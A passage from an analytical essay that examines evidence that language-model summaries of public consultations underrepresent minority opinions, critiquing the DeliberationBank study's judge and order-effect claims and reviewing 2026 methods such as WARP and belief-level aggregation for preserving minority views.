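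The random group in the table is a control. The researchers picked opinions at random, in the same proportion as the unusual ones, and compared them with the rest. The difference was close to zero, so the gap for unusual opinions is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling. They also report that this gap was 34 times the random one, but the ratio means little because a random group should show no gap on average, and dividing by a number close to zero can produce a ratio of almost any size.

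Some gap may also be unavoidable, because a proportional summary has little room for the reasons behind a rare view, and people who hold that view may rate a brief mention 4 instead of 5. The study included no summaries written by people, so it can't show whether the models did worse than a careful human writer would. The prompt asked only for an overall summary of the comments, so the results don't show how well models can include minority views when told to.

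### Could the judge have created the gap?

The control rules out chance but not errors by the judge. Software that looks for unusual text may pick out comments that are very short, badly written or off topic. If the judge tends to give such comments low scores whatever the summary contains, unusual opinions will seem poorly represented. Rare views are also rare in the training data, so the judge has fewer examples from which to learn how people with those views rate summaries. Its accuracy, measured by correlation, could be 0.47 overall and much lower for the minority, but the published figures don't separate the two groups.

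The real gap could also be larger than 0.08. A model that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to make predictions close to the average, which makes differences between groups look smaller.

DeliberationBank already contains the data for a better test. All 4,500 human raters wrote their own opinion before rating a summary, so researchers could identify the raters with unusual opinions and compare their ratings directly with everyone else's. That would show whether people with unusual views feel less well represented, and whether the judge's errors differ between the two groups.

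The study is less convincing on whether the order of comments biases summaries. The researchers warn in the abstract and introduction that models are sensitive to order, but in an appendix they report a test that found no consistent effect. They gave GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen3 model lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, checked whether those near the beginning or end were better represented, and concluded that position isn't a major source of bias in their setting. The test doesn't support their warning, though it doesn't rule out an order effect either, because they didn't shuffle the same comments and compare the resulting summaries. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still cites the study as evidence that summaries depend on input order, as well as that they underrepresent minorities.

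### Keeping minority views in the summary

That citation adds no new measurement of the minority gap. Other work from 2026 is indirectly relevant because it tests ways to keep minority views in summaries, though mostly summaries of reviews rather than political opinions.

A summary can leave out a minority view because the model never received it. Many systems search a large collection and give the model only the few texts most relevant to a question. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) point out in *WARP* that this search favours majority opinion. Even if 40% of a hotel's guests complain about noise, the selected reviews may all be positive, and a summary faithful to them would mislead readers about the hotel. The paper's method uses the Wasserstein distance to choose reviews whose distribution of sentiment matches that of the whole collection.

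On Yelp hotel reviews, the distance fell from 13.6 with ordinary search to 2.8, but part of this improvement is unrelated to minority views. Only 40% of the reviews from ordinary search were about the right hotel, and removing the others would alone have reduced the distance to about 7.4.

Thakur and colleagues also had five language models compare the resulting answers. The panel preferred the new method in 51 comparisons and ordinary search in 8, but the other 97 were ties. The results also depended on the judges' instructions. The new method did better than one that merely selects varied reviews when the judges assessed whether an answer showed how common each view was, but the two did about equally well when the judges checked only whether every view appeared. Someone therefore has to choose between proportional and equal representation before an automated judge can determine whether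 a summary is fair.

*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) similarly sorts opinions by features such as topic, sentiment and emotion, then summarises a balanced sample. This covered more topics than a random sample and used far less text than the full collection. The paper leaves prioritising minority views to future work. Better selection also can't explain or remove the gap in DeliberationBank, because the models there were given all the comments.

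A different remedy is to separate deciding what the group thinks from writing the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. A model first reduces each review to a list of judgments, such as "pacing: negative". An algorithm then looks for the overall description that disagrees least with the reviews, and a language model puts it into words. Without the separate aggregation step, some strong models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well, but others did much worse. Results were more consistent across models with the step included.

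Whether this procedure keeps a minority view depends on how the algorithm combines the disagreements. Suppose 70 critics like a film's pacing and 30 don't. If the algorithm minimises the total number of contradictions, it chooses "good", which contradicts 30 critics, over "bad", which contradicts 70, and the summary leaves out the minority view. If it minimises the largest disagreement with any one critic, "good" and "bad" tie, and averaging them gives "mixed". Choosing between these methods is a decision about whose views count, like choosing a social welfare function, but a developer can easily mistake it for a technical detail.

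The method also discards people's reasons. "Keep the square open, because my customers can't carry furniture to the bus" would become "closure: negative". The council would learn that somebody objected, but not that a loading bay might solve the problem. For a public consultation, the intermediate list would need to include the main reasons for each position and how many people gave them. An analyst could then check the list against the comments before the model writes anything, which is much less work than checking every finished summary against every comment.
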